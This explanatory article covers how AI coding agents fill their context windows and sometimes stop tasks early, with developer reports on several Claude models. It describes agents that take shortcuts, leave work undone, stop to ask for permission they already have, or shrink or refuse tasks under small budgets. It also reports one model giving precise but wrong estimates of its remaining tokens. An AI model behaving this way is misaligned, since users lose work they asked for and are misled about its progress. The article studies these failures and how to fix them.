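# Early wrap-up by AI agents as the context window fills

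## How an agent session fills its context window, and how it ends

Early wrap-up is when an AI agent ends a task with steps remaining, though it still has the means to do them. An agent is a large language model that can use tools to read files, run commands or search the web, and it works through a task over many steps, often without anyone approving each one. In long sessions, some agents stop short and summarise the work so far, list the remainder as next steps, or report that the task is too large to complete. Stopping short is sometimes right, and judging when requires some knowledge of how a session fills its context window and what can end it.

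Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. The model keeps no memory between requests, so each request must include everything it needs from earlier steps, and requests get longer as a task continues.

### The agent loop

The harness is the program that runs the model's tool calls, manages its context and decides whether the session continues. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its own instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool call, the harness runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends everything back. This repeats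 until the model responds with a message for the user and no tool call. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one.

Anthropic's guide to the loop behind Claude Code, its coding agent, includes an example in which a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the tests, which pass. In the fourth, it reports the fix in a sentence of text, and the loop ends. By then the prompt contains both files and the output of both test runs, because nothing leaves the context window between turns.

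Almost everything in a session takes up space in the context window. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* lists the system prompt, every message, tool results, images, documents, tool definitions and the model's output, including the reasoning text it writes before answering. Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models keep that reasoning in the history by default, whereas earlier Opus models drop it at the next user message, so the same task can fill the window faster on a newer model. Caching lets a provider reuse computation on repeated text, which makes that text cheaper but frees no space. A developer who posted *Responses API* on OpenAI's forum kept getting an error about an exceeded context window even though the users' messages were very short, and suspected the file-search tool or the accumulated history.

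### The arithmetic of a filling window

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose the window holds 200,000 tokens, the instructions and tool definitions take up 20,000, and each step (one tool call and its result) adds about 3,000. After *n* steps the history is 20,000 + 3,000*n* tokens long, so the window is full after 60 steps. A window of 1 million tokens would have room for 326 steps.

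| Steps done | Tokens in the history | Left in a 200,000 window | Left in a 1,000,000 window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 180,000 | 980,000 |
| 30 | 110,000 | 90,000 | 890,000 |
| 50 | 170,000 | 30,000 | 830,000 |
| 60 | 200,000 | 0 | 800,000 |
| 326 | 998,000 | none | 2,000 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and their successors have a context window of one million tokens, while older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 have 200,000.

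Real sessions differ from the table in two ways. First, the model needs room to write. A session that has used all 200,000 tokens has no space for a closing message, so the agent in the example would have to begin its last message after step 59 at the latest. OpenAI builds this reserve into its limits. Its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and the remaining 128,000 for output. At 3,000 tokens a step, the input limit would stop the example session after 300 steps.

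Steps also vary in size. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's developers, uses a research agent that reads eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each. With 20,000 tokens of instructions, only four of these documents fit into a 200,000-token window. An average of 3,000 tokens a step is therefore a poor guide to whether the next step will fit.

Filling a larger window also takes disproportionately more input, because the model processes the whole history at every step. The example uses about 6.5 million input tokens over 60 steps and about 165 million over 326 steps, or about 25 times as many for five times the steps. Caching removes most of the repeated computation when it works, but OpenAI still doubles its input price for GPT-6 Astra on any request above 272,000 tokens, a length the example reaches after 84 steps. It can therefore make sense for a harness to shorten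 the history long before the window is full.

### Making room

Compaction replaces earlier parts of a session with a summary so the same agent can continue. Codex does this automatically once the token count passes a threshold. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, a guide to another agent harness, gives a default threshold of 90% of the window. In the example, that is 180,000 tokens, which the session crosses at step 54. If the summary took 10,000 tokens, the history would shrink to 30,000 and the agent would have about 50 more steps before the next compaction. Summarizing loses detail, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost.

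Context trimming deletes old material, usually tool results, without summarising it. Anthropic's version, as He describes it, leaves a short placeholder and the record of the tool call, so the agent can fetch the data again.

A context reset ends the session and starts a new agent with an empty window. The new agent depends on a handoff note, which is a file or message describing what the user asked for, what is done and what remains.

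### Three endings

A session ordinarily ends when the agent sends a response without a tool call. Neither Codex nor Claude Code requires a special command to signal that the work is finished, so a question to the user or a promise to continue with the remaining files stops the loop just as a report of completed work does. Anthropic's API usually labels such a response "end_turn", whether or not the task is complete. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* explains the label as the natural completion of a response.

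A cap set by the harness can stop a session before the agent has finished. Claude Code lets a developer limit the number of turns or the money spent, and a run that reaches either limit ends with an error code and may have no final message. With a limit of two turns, the test-repair session above would have ended before the edit. Evaluators and operators often limit running time too, with the same effect.

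On Anthropic's interface, a request whose input alone exceeds the window fails with a message that the prompt is too long. If the input fits but the reply runs into the limit, Claude 4.5 and newer models return what they have written so far, labeled as having exceeded the context window. The agent in the example, with 197,000 tokens of history, could send a request that allows an 8,000-token reply, and the reply would break off after 3,000. OpenAI also rejects oversized requests by default. The *Module* page on truncation in its Ruby library documentation describes an automatic setting that instead drops items from the beginning of the conversation. The session can then continue, but it may lose the user's original request, which tends to be at the beginning.

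An overflow doesn't always end the session. According to Anthropic's reference on Claude Code's errors, when the input and the space reserved for the reply together exceed the limit, the program retries with a smaller reserve. If no reduction makes the request fit, it compacts the history.

Of these endings only the final message is a decision by the model. The distinction is easy to lose in practice, because a harness may record all of them simply as the end of a run. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, keeps separate labels for a turn limit, a total-token limit and an exceeded context window, and anyone counting early wrap-ups needs labels of this kind. A sample loop in Anthropic's documentation shows how the confusion arises. It continues if the response asks for a tool and otherwise returns the response as final, so a reply that hit its length limit halfway through would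 leave the loop by the same door as a finished one. (Elsewhere on the same page Anthropic advises developers to check the reason every time.)

Some sessions end in ways that look like the model's decision but are largely caused by the harness. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes returns an empty response, two or three tokens long, directly after a tool result. A common cause is a harness that inserts user text after every tool result, so the model picks up the pattern and ends its turn to let the user speak. OpenAI's *Conversation state* guide gives a related warning that if GPT-5.5 appears to treat a progress update as its final answer, developers should check that their software preserves a field marking the phase of each message. Neither fault is related to session length, but a careless count of early wrap-ups would include both.

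### When stopping is right

An agent wraps up early when it decides to stop even though work remains and it has the means to do it. Those means include tokens, permissions, working tools and answers that only the user can give, so an agent that stops to ask for a missing password has not wrapped up early.

The useful test of whether an agent had to stop for lack of tokens is whether the session would have continued if the agent had made another tool call instead of writing its final message. In the example session, with no compaction and 5,000 tokens left, an average step would fit but a large file would not. If the request overflows, the session ends with an error, and anything the agent knew but had not written down is lost. The agent should therefore save its state, preferably in a handoff note, and stop.

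If the same session runs in a harness that compacts the history when the window is 90% full, stopping early is a mistake. After step 50, the agent has 30,000 tokens left and stops, writing that it is running out of room, with half the files still untouched. Four steps later, the harness would have compacted the history and made space for dozens more steps. The mistake would be even clearer with a million-token window, where 830,000 tokens would remain.

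As the context window fills, an agent has a much stronger reason to save its progress than to stop working. Compaction replaces the history with a summary and loses detail, so the agent benefits from writing down its progress first. That note takes a few hundred tokens and is useful whether or not the session continues. Ending the session is justified only if the harness would not have continued it.

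A turn cap can also be a reason to stop early, even with most of the window empty. Claude Code counts the closing text as a turn, so under a limit of 60 turns, an agent that is still calling tools on turn 60 ends with an error and no report. It would be sensible for that agent to stop at turn 59 with its work in order.

The compaction threshold and the turn cap are settings in the harness, and they reach the model only if someone puts them in the prompt. Most models also receive no running count of their remaining tokens. Among Claude models, only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 get one automatically. An agent can therefore follow a sound rule, such as "save and stop when space is short", and still stop at the wrong time because its estimate of the remaining space is wrong or because it has not been told that the harness will free more.

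### Context anxiety and context rot

Developers of coding agents use the term "context anxiety" for early wrap-up that seems to follow from such a misjudgement. The term dates from September 2025 and applies when a model believes it is near its token limit. It describes behaviour and does not imply feeling. An Anthropic engineering post on long-running harnesses uses the term and distinguishes this problem from the loss of coherence on lengthy tasks as the window fills.

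That second problem belongs with context rot, the decline in a model's accuracy or recall as its context gets longer, whether or not a limit is near. An early study to use that name is Chroma's *Context Rot* (July 2025), a technical report. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has some commercial interest in short prompts. Its main experiment hid one sentence in other text and asked a question that the sentence answered. Chroma kept the question and the sentence fixed and tested eight lengths of surrounding text, with the sentence in eleven different positions. Across the 18 models, accuracy fell as the text grew, and it fell faster when the wording of the question was further from that of the hidden sentence. Since the models could find the same sentence in a short text, the difficulty of the question cannot explain the drop.

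Another of Chroma's tests used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered them once from the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once from the relevant passages alone, about 300 tokens. All the model families did markedly better on the short version. This test isolates the effect of length less well, because a model given the full history must also find the relevant passages, but it is closer to what an agent faces.

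The report tested models that are now more than a year old on single questions. It did not study how agents decide when to stop, and Chroma offers no mechanism for the decline. One related finding is that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lost much of their accuracy on the long histories by declining to answer. In one case, Sonnet 4 replied that the dates it needed were missing from a history that contained them. An agent that gave up a search like this, with plenty of window left, would produce a transcript much like that of an agent that stopped to avoid running out.

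Context rot depends on how much text is already in the window, while context anxiety depends on the model's estimate of how much space is left. After step 50, the example session has 170,000 tokens of history whether the window holds 200,000 tokens or a million. If context rot were the only cause, an agent should do equally badly in both windows. If it stops in the smaller window but continues in the larger one, with the same model, the same history and accurate information about the limit, the remaining space is the likelier cause.

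## What developers of coding agents reported

The term "context anxiety" comes from Cognition, which changed its coding agent Devin because of the behaviour. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (29 September 2025), the company explained why it had not simply put Anthropic's new model into Devin's existing harness. Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that tracked its own context window, and it worked differently as the window filled.

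Near the limit of its context window, Sonnet 4.5 summarised its progress unprompted and settled more quickly on fixes that would finish the task. A careful agent should do something like that when space is short. But the model also took shortcuts and left tasks incomplete when it thought it was near the limit, and Cognition saw this happen even when plenty of room was left.

The model consistently underestimated its remaining space, and it gave the wrong figures with great precision. If the agent in the example session estimated that it had 8,400 tokens left when it had 30,000, it would plan for two more steps instead of ten, so a closing summary would seem sensible. A persistent underestimate can cause early stops but not overruns. The precision also does some harm, because a user who reads "8,400 tokens left" in a transcript has little reason to doubt it. Cognition published no sample figures,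 so outsiders can't tell whether the typical error was a few thousand tokens or most of the window.

Sonnet 4.5 also ran several commands or read several files at once early in a session, then became more cautious as it approached the context limit. Cognition inferred that training had taught the model to anticipate how many tokens its calls would produce. The usual order of programming work could also explain the change. An agent can read many files in parallel at the start, but later it has to edit a file, run the tests and edit again in sequence. It would therefore make fewer parallel calls late in a session even if it did not track how full its window was. Much the same reasoning applies to progress summaries, which usually come near the end of a task anyway. Tasks left unfinished while the window still had room are much harder to explain this way.

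The parallel calls probably made the problem worse. In the example, four calls per step would add 12,000 tokens instead of 3,000 and fill the 200,000-token window after 15 steps. Cognition noted that parallel calls made sessions feel faster but also used up context faster, which brought on the anxiety.

### Prompting against early wrap-up

Cognition prompted Sonnet 4.5 "pretty aggressively" to keep going but found that instructions at the start of the conversation were not enough. The team had to put reminders at both the beginning and the end of the prompt to keep the model from wrapping up too soon.

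Cognition didn't explain why position matters, but distance may be the reason. The history accumulates after the opening instructions, so after step 50 of the example session, 150,000 tokens of tool calls and results separate those instructions from the point where the model writes its next message. A reminder at the end of the prompt is always close to that point. If context rot weakens distant instructions as it weakens the recall of distant facts, the second reminder may have been countering context rot as well as context anxiety.

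Each new tool result pushes a reminder further from the end of the context. The harness can add a fresh copy at every step and let the old ones pile up, or it can delete the old copy each time, which changes earlier text and forfeits the savings from caching. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, a guide to a model released in September 2026, describes a feature that avoids both problems. The harness appends a new system message after each round of tool results, and Anthropic's interface hides the earlier copies from the model and doesn't charge for them. Anthropic recommends this for a reminder about batching tool calls, but a reminder to finish the work could be sent the same way. For developers without the feature, Anthropic suggests adding a line of text after the tool results in the user's message. Anthropic also says that a similar pattern can lead Claude to return empty replies,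 so a badly placed reminder not to stop might itself end a session.

Within a month of Cognition's post, Anthropic gave similar advice. Its *Claude 4 best practices* warned that Claude may "naturally try to wrap up work" as it approaches the context limit, and offered a sample instruction for harnesses that compact the history or save it to files. Cognition had tried to override the behaviour, whereas this instruction tells the model that the harness will compact the window automatically, so the work can continue. It also asks the model to save its progress before then.

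The current version of the instruction, in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, ends by telling the model never to stop a task early, however little context remains. That is good advice only if the harness compacts the context, since otherwise an agent that followed it would work until a request exceeded the context window. Neither Cognition nor Anthropic published figures on how often the model still stopped early with these prompts.

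### From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5

Anthropic reported the same behaviour in its own work in a 2026 post on long-running harnesses, which is the source of the distinction between context anxiety and loss of coherence. Its engineers found that Sonnet 4.5 showed context anxiety so strongly that compaction alone could not sustain long tasks. They had to end sessions and start fresh agents instead, which made each run slower, more complex and more expensive.

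It is odd that compaction didn't help more, since an agent with an accurate sense of its remaining space would have no reason to hurry once the harness had shortened its history. Anthropic's explanation is that compaction doesn't give the agent a clean slate. This is consistent with Cognition's finding that the model's estimates of its remaining space didn't match the real count. It is also consistent with the summary carrying over remarks about running short of space. Anthropic published nothing that would distinguish these two possibilities.

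According to the harness post, Claude Opus 4.5 "largely removed" the behaviour on its own, so the engineer dropped the fresh starts and ran the agents in one continuous session with automatic compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a later post by other engineers, makes the stronger claim that the behaviour was "gone" with Opus 4.5 in the same harness and that the resets had become "dead weight".

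Unlike "gone", "largely removed" allows for occasional cases. The difference is small, but it can't be settled without counts. Suppose the engineers had watched 30 long Opus 4.5 sessions and seen no early wrap-up. If the true rate were 9.5%, they would still see none about one time in twenty, so a developer could honestly call the behaviour gone and then see it again the following week.

The phrase "the same harness" also needs care. A harness that starts a fresh agent before the window fills gives a model few chances to wrap up early, so the absence of early wrap-up under resets is weak evidence about the model. The runs after the engineer removed the resets are more informative, but other things had also changed by then. The earlier harness had one agent that drew up a task list and another that built one feature at a time. The Opus 4.5 version in the harness post added an evaluator, which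 tested each stage of the work and sent it back with detailed feedback if it fell short on any criterion. The evaluator would soon have sent an agent that stopped halfway through a feature back to work. If the posts describe these runs, some of the improvement could come from the evaluator.

Accounts differ on which model resolved the problem. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026) is a talk that drew on the same harness work at Anthropic. In it, Prabaker attributed context anxiety to Opus 4.5 and said that it disappeared in the team's experiments with Opus 4.6, one model later than the harness post reported. The published write-up of the talk mentions the conflict. Prabaker may have misspoken, or Opus 4.5 may have kept a trace of the behaviour that one engineer counted and another ignored. In all the accounts, the problem had gone,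 or nearly gone, by Opus 4.6.

Wilson also reported Sonnet 4.5 runs of roughly 30 hours, without naming a benchmark. A model prone to early wrap-up can evidently work for more than a day in at least one harness, so a long run doesn't show that a model lacks the tendency.

Opus 4.6 still left work unfinished, although Anthropic's staff considered it free of context anxiety. In one experiment, it built a music production program in the browser over about four hours. After the second round of testing, the record button still captured no sound, and the user could not split a clip or resize it by dragging its edge. Anthropic concluded that the agent building the program would still miss details or leave placeholders if nobody checked its work. Unfinished features are therefore not a reliable sign of context anxiety.

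### Reports on later models

Developers still report early wrap-up in models current in late 2026, though Anthropic now describes the form tied to context limits as rare. The clearest account is in Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, which covers a model Anthropic still lists as current. In very long sessions, Fable 5 occasionally suggests a new session, offers to summarise and hand over, or trims its own work. Anthropic says the most frequent trigger is a harness that shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. If a harness must show the countdown, the guide suggests telling the model that it has ample context and should continue.

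The same guide separately describes early stopping that it does not link to the token limit. Deep into a long session, Fable 5 sometimes ends its turn by announcing the next step without making the tool call, or stops to ask for permission it already has. Anthropic notes that a reply of "continue" is enough to restart the work. Because the agent resumes in the same window with the same tools, it already had the means to continue when it stopped.

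The guide to Fable 5.1 also describes this second pattern, in complex tasks that run without supervision. Its suggested prompt instructs the model to check its last paragraph before ending a turn and, if that paragraph contains a plan or a promise, to do the work immediately. The prompt also includes the line "Do not stop because the context or session is long." The guide has no separate entry on concern about the context budget, so that line is its only reference to the older problem. The line may reflect something Anthropic saw in Fable 5.1 or be a precaution carried over from earlier models. Anthropic attributes much of the prompt's effect to its opening sentence, which tells the model that the user is not watching. This suggests many of these stops come from a habit of checking in with the user, which would have little to do with tokens.

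The evidence for other Claude models is thinner. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which covers all its current models, still warns about wrapping up near the limit. But the wording has barely changed since October 2025 and may be left over from Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic now marks as deprecated. The page also lists "early stopping in long agent prompts" as a topic in Anthropic's guide to Claude Haiku 5.5, though this could mean long sessions or long instructions.

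Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* doesn't include early wrap-up among the behaviours that most often need correction. Most of the problems it describes are excesses, such as writing at length, widening the scope of tasks, checking work more than necessary and delegating too readily. Anthropic also claims that the model completes full tasks without leaving placeholders and follows instructions consistently throughout its million-token window. Early wrap-up could still occur occasionally in Opus 5, since the list covers only the most common problems. None of these accounts covers Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, newer models named in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*.

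Cognition's more recent comments appear in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story published in July. Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, describes asking Fable 5 to keep working until he woke up and finding that it had made real progress for eight hours. He says that earlier models investigating an incident would "confidently claim the first plausible thing they discover and then stop." He attributes this to training that rewarded giving an answer no matter what, so this early wrap-up is unrelated to the context window.

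Alberti's account is hard to reconcile with Cognition's own post from ten months earlier, in September 2025. He says that before Fable, agents could stay on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour." The earlier post said that multi-hour sessions were dramatically faster and more reliable with Sonnet 4.5. Both statements accompanied praise for a new model, and launch material of this kind may understate what earlier models could do.

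Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, made a similar comparison when Claude Opus 4.8 launched. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, quotes him as saying that the model catches its own bugs "instead of declaring victory early." Cherny did not connect this to session length. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished has a different problem from one with context anxiety, which misjudges how much space it has left. Telling the first agent that it has plenty of tokens left would not help.

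*Agent ends turn after updateTodos only*, a user's bug report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes a failure in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that resembles early wrap-up. According to the user, the agent worked for a little over a minute, marked two of three items on its list, announced that it would save its changes to a file, and then ended its turn without editing anything. The user saw the same failure in a fresh chat, with a prompt that explicitly required the agent to finish the edits, so a full context window is an unlikely cause and the report doesn't support the idea that GPT-5.5 suffers from context anxiety. The symptoms match OpenAI's warning about software that drops GPT-5.5's phase markers, but the report doesn't establish that this was the cause.

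### What reports of this kind can establish

Cognition and Anthropic were well placed to notice early wrap-up because both run long agent sessions as part of their business, and Alberti's team has tried nearly every generation of Claude in Devin. Both companies saw it in Sonnet 4.5 with different harnesses, so a fault in one harness is unlikely to explain it. Their reports are enough to establish that agents can wrap up early while the context window still has room.

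The developers' reports can't show how often agents wrapped up early. That would require the number of long sessions, the number that came near the context limit, and the number in each group that ended with work undone. Cognition reported that the rebuilt Devin was twice as fast, scored 12% higher on the company's own tests and planned 18% better, but those figures compare the whole agent before and after the rebuild and don't measure early stopping separately.

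Without counts, developers could overestimate or underestimate how often agents wrap up early. A session that ends with a message about low tokens is easy to notice and remember. If an agent skips the last three files because tokens are low but doesn't mention it, developers may mistake this for carelessness. Some sessions that end near the limit would have ended there anyway because the agent was stuck.

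The two companies have different commercial interests in their claims. Cognition sells the engineering that surrounds the model, so it benefits from describing a model that needed careful handling. Anthropic sells the models, and it admitted the problem in Sonnet 4.5 when it could offer a newer model without it. Its statement that Opus 4.5 removed the behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than its admission that Sonnet 4.5 had it. The notes on Fable 5 deserve more trust because they describe a fault in a model that Anthropic is still selling.

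The reports are weakest on what causes the early wrap-up. Anthropic writes that Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up "as it sensed its context limit approaching," which mixes an explanation into the description. Cognition did not train the model, so its remarks about the training are guesses. An agent's own statement that it is running out of room is not proof either, because it could plausibly write that when stopping for another reason, such as a task that has become difficult. The behaviour could also be a habit from training, if the model learned in harnesses that cut runs off at the limit and so rewarded finishing before it.

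Neither company published a comparison of the same model with the same history under two different limits, which would distinguish between these possibilities. Cognition came close when it enabled a million-token window, capped use at 200,000 tokens, and found that Sonnet 4.5 stopped rushing.

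## What models are told about their remaining tokens

Anthropic's interface adds a running token count to the conversation, so Sonnet 4.5 doesn't have to work out how full its context window is. Anthropic calls this feature context awareness. Cognition's trial of the million-token window changed a number in the model's prompt.

### Context awareness

Anthropic's interface puts the total budget, 200,000 tokens, into the system prompt of every request. After each tool call, it adds a line giving the tokens used, the total and the remainder, such as "Token usage: 35000/200000; 165000 remaining". Images count toward the total. Developers don't have to turn the feature on or write this text themselves.

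The example session, which starts with 20,000 tokens and adds 3,000 a step, would produce that line after step 5. After step 50, the line would show 170,000 tokens used and 30,000 remaining. Those figures are correct, but the model can't tell from the tags whether the harness will compact the history and let the session continue.

Cognition found that the model consistently underestimated its remaining space, which is odd because the model receives exact figures. The count goes out of date between tool calls as the model writes more text, but this doesn't explain the error, because an out-of-date count shows more space than is left and would make the estimates too high. Cognition published no transcripts that would explain the error. The model may have been subtracting space for work it still planned to do, or it may have made poor use of the count.

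Anthropic's pages disagree about which models receive the tags. An overview of the Claude 4.5 models (copy from December 2025) has the longest list, with six models, including Opus 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4. The general prompting guide (copy from October 2026) names Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The latest and most explicit version, the documentation on context windows (copy from November 2026), names only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 and states that no other model receives the tags.

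The disagreement affects how to interpret the finding by Anthropic's engineers that context anxiety was largely gone in Opus 4.5. If Opus 4.5 received the running count, a count alone doesn't produce the behaviour, and something in the newer model's training probably removed it. If it received no count, the engineers changed the model and removed the count at the same time, and either change could explain the result.

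Anthropic and Cognition described opposite effects of the token count on Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 release notes that the model's awareness of the count "helps prevent premature task abandonment". Anthropic's October 2025 documentation page *Understanding the context window* adds that Anthropic trained the model to use the count to keep working on a task until the end. It compares a model without a count to a contestant in "a cooking show without a clock". Cognition attributed the shortcuts and unfinished tasks it saw to the same awareness.

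Telling a model how many tokens remain could prevent early wrap-up at one point in a session and encourage it at another. Without a count, a model might stop at 60,000 tokens because it wrongly thinks the window is nearly full, and a count would correct that mistake. At 170,000 tokens, the same model would see from the count that the limit is close and might hurry. A clock in a cooking show marks a real deadline, but a session can continue past the end of the window if the harness compacts the context.

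Neither company published a comparison of Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks with and without the tags, which would show the effect of the token count. Anthropic presented context awareness as an improvement over Sonnet 4, although its December list includes Sonnet 4 among the models with this feature. Cognition compared Sonnet 4.5 with the earlier models it had used in Devin. In both cases, the earlier models differed from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates that effect.

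### Cognition's large-window workaround

While looking for ways to stop Sonnet 4.5 from rushing, Cognition's engineers enabled the beta of Anthropic's million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. According to Cognition, the model then believed it had "plenty of runway" and behaved normally, without the shortcuts or the drop in performance.

The budget shown in the tags changed with the size of the window. In October 2025 Anthropic listed three possible budgets: 200,000 tokens as standard, 500,000 for enterprise customers of its chat product, and 1 million for organizations with access to the beta. After 150,000 tokens, the count would show 50,000 remaining (25%) with the standard window and 850,000 remaining (85%) with the beta enabled. Even at Cognition's cap of 200,000 tokens, the beta count would still show 80% of the window free, so it never reached the range in which Cognition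 had seen the model rush.

The larger figure correctly gave the size of the window but overstated how many tokens the model could use before reaching the harness's cap. At 150,000 tokens, the model had 50,000 left before the harness would step in, whichever window Cognition had enabled. The workaround replaced a count that made the end look too near with one that made it look much too far away. Overestimating the remaining tokens does less harm when the harness can continue past its cap.

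This is the strongest evidence in the developers' reports that how much space appears to remain affects when an agent stops. A history of 150,000 tokens is equally long under both windows, so context rot can't explain why the model did better under one of them. Cognition also noticed that the model wrote more summary text the shorter its context window was, which fits the idea that the model responds to how much space it appears to have left.

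But the workaround changed the actual limit as well as the displayed one. Near the end of a 200,000-token window, the model has little room left for a reply, which is a real reason to be brief. The larger window leaves plenty of room at the same point.

The other differences probably matter less. Anthropic restricted the beta to organizations in its usage tier 4 or with custom rate limits, and it applied separate rate limits to long requests. It also charged twice the input price and 1.5 times the output price for requests above 200,000 tokens, which Cognition's cap avoided. These conditions could affect a session's speed and cost, but they give the model no obvious reason to stop. Cognition had also strengthened its prompts against early wrap-up, but it didn't report whether the reminders stayed in place during the trial or how many tasks went unfinished under either window.

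Developers can no longer repeat the trial through Anthropic's interface, if its documentation is up to date. According to the November 2026 copy, Sonnet 4.5 has a window of 200,000 tokens and the tag shows the same figure. Newer models with million-token windows receive no automatic count.

### Task budgets

Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a documentation page from June 2026, describes a beta feature that lets developers give some newer models a token allowance for a whole task, covering reasoning, tool calls, tool results and written output. The smallest allowance is 20,000 tokens. A countdown in the prompt shows the model how much is left, so that it can prioritize its work and finish with a report when the allowance runs low. The page lists support for Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7. Haiku 4.5 has context awareness but doesn't support task budgets.

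A task budget measures something different from the context window. The harness sends the whole history again with every request, but the budget counts each piece of text only once. Anthropic works through a security audit with an allowance of 100,000 tokens:

| Turn | New text the model processes | Counted in this turn | Left in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning and a tool call | 5,000 | 95,000 |
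| 2 | A tool result of 2,800 tokens, then reasoning and another call | 6,800 | 88,200 |
| 3 | A tool result of 1,200 tokens, then the final report | 7,200 | 81,000 |

Compaction frees room in the context window but doesn't restore the agent's token allowance. When a harness replaces 150,000 tokens of history with a 10,000-token summary, the original tokens still count as used. The server doesn't keep a record of tokens used before compaction, so the developer has to send the remaining allowance with the next request. Otherwise the countdown starts again from the full total.

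Anthropic warns that if a developer lowers the remaining allowance while resending the full history, the countdown falls too fast and the model wraps up earlier than the budget requires. In the audit example, 11,800 tokens are gone after the second turn. If the developer lowers the allowance to 88,200 and the server subtracts the same tokens again, the countdown shows about 76,400. The gap widens with every turn, and the developer can't see it because Anthropic's responses never include the countdown.

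A correct countdown can also make an agent stop early if the token budget is too small. In Anthropic's example, a model given 20,000 tokens for a coding task that takes several hours may refuse the task, greatly reduce its scope, or stop with a partial result. Anthropic advises developers who see unexpected early stops to raise the budget before they adjust anything else. To choose a budget, it suggests running typical tasks without one, recording how many tokens each uses, and starting at the 99th percentile, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds.

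An agent that stops near the end of its task budget hasn't necessarily wrapped up early. A developer who sets a budget of 64,000 tokens in a million-token window has asked the agent to stop with most of the window empty. The budget is only advisory, and the model may exceed it to finish an action that would be disruptive to interrupt. For a firm limit, developers have to use settings the model can't control, such as a cap on the length of each reply. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's managed agents, describes another, a spending cap that pauses the session when its cost reaches the limit.

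Task budgets would allow a cleaner test than Cognition's workaround. A researcher could repeatedly send the same recorded session to the same model with two different budgets and compare how often the next message ends the task. Because the model would have the same amount of context left in both cases, any difference would come from the budget it was shown. The result might not apply to Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained with a different kind of token count.

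### Explaining what happens at the limit

A count of remaining tokens is easier for a model to use correctly if it knows what happens when the count reaches zero. For harnesses with automatic compaction, Anthropic suggests telling the model this. The model still sees the count, but it knows that a low number means its context will soon be compacted, not that it has to stop working.

Anthropic also offers a shorter instruction for very long tasks. It encourages the model to use its entire output context, as long as it doesn't run out with significant uncommitted work. This version includes no promise of compaction. With 30,000 tokens left in the example session, an agent following it would commit its edits and then continue working, which is sensible whether or not the harness can free up context.

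Claude Code shows users how full the context window is but doesn't pass that figure to the model. *context-awareness*, a third-party plugin, adds it. Each time the user sends a message, the plugin tells the model how much of the window it has used, about how much each tool call takes, and about how many calls it has left (for example, 32%, 0.38% and 179 calls). It also adds a shorter line, with little more than the percentage used, after every tenth tool call, or after every call once the window is 70% full.

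The plugin also gives the model guidelines for each level. Between 80% and 90%, they recommend a fresh session for substantial new work. Above 90%, they state that compaction is imminent and that the model should wrap up and commit its work. The plugin scales its percentages to the compaction threshold, so 90% in the example session is 162,000 tokens, which the agent passes at step 48. The harness would compact the history at step 54. Saving its work would prepare the agent well for compaction, but if it took "wrap up" to mean ending the task, it would stop six steps before the harness freed up space.

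The plugin's page includes no test results. It quotes Claude's opinion that the number of remaining calls guides its decisions most, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. In Anthropic's experience with Fable 5, a visible countdown was the most frequent trigger for offers to stop, which suggests that such lines carry some risk. Still, a rough number of remaining calls may be easier for a model to plan with than a token count, and the best available experiment on displayed budgets used calls.

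### Experiments with a displayed budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared agents that could see a running budget with agents that couldn't. The researchers limited tool calls, not tokens. They argued that tool calls more directly limit how much an agent can find out, and that it is often impractical to set an accurate token budget in advance for a task with many steps. Their Budget Tracker adds a short block after each tool result showing how many calls have been used and how many remain.

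The main experiments used a plain agent loop with two tools, web search and page reading. The agent could call each tool up to 100 times per question, and the run ended when it answered or reached either limit. The questions came from BrowseComp (1,266 questions that require persistent browsing), a Chinese counterpart (289 questions), and a difficult general exam (200 of its questions). The team tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and averaged three runs of each combination.

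Without the tracker, the agents left most of their allowed calls unused when the limit was high. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.2 searches and 1.4 page reads per BrowseComp question when it could make 100 calls of each, and it answered 12.6% of the questions correctly. It made almost as many searches, 13.8, with a limit of 30. Gemini 2.5 Flash searched about twice as much, and 43% of its runs hit the limit of 30, while fewer than 3% hit the limit of 100.

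The researchers attribute the early endings to agents believing they had a good enough answer or were stuck. A shortage of tokens played no part. The harness kept only the most recent tool result in the prompt, and the window wasn't full when the agents stopped. These stops are therefore more like the premature answers Alberti described at Cognition than like context anxiety.

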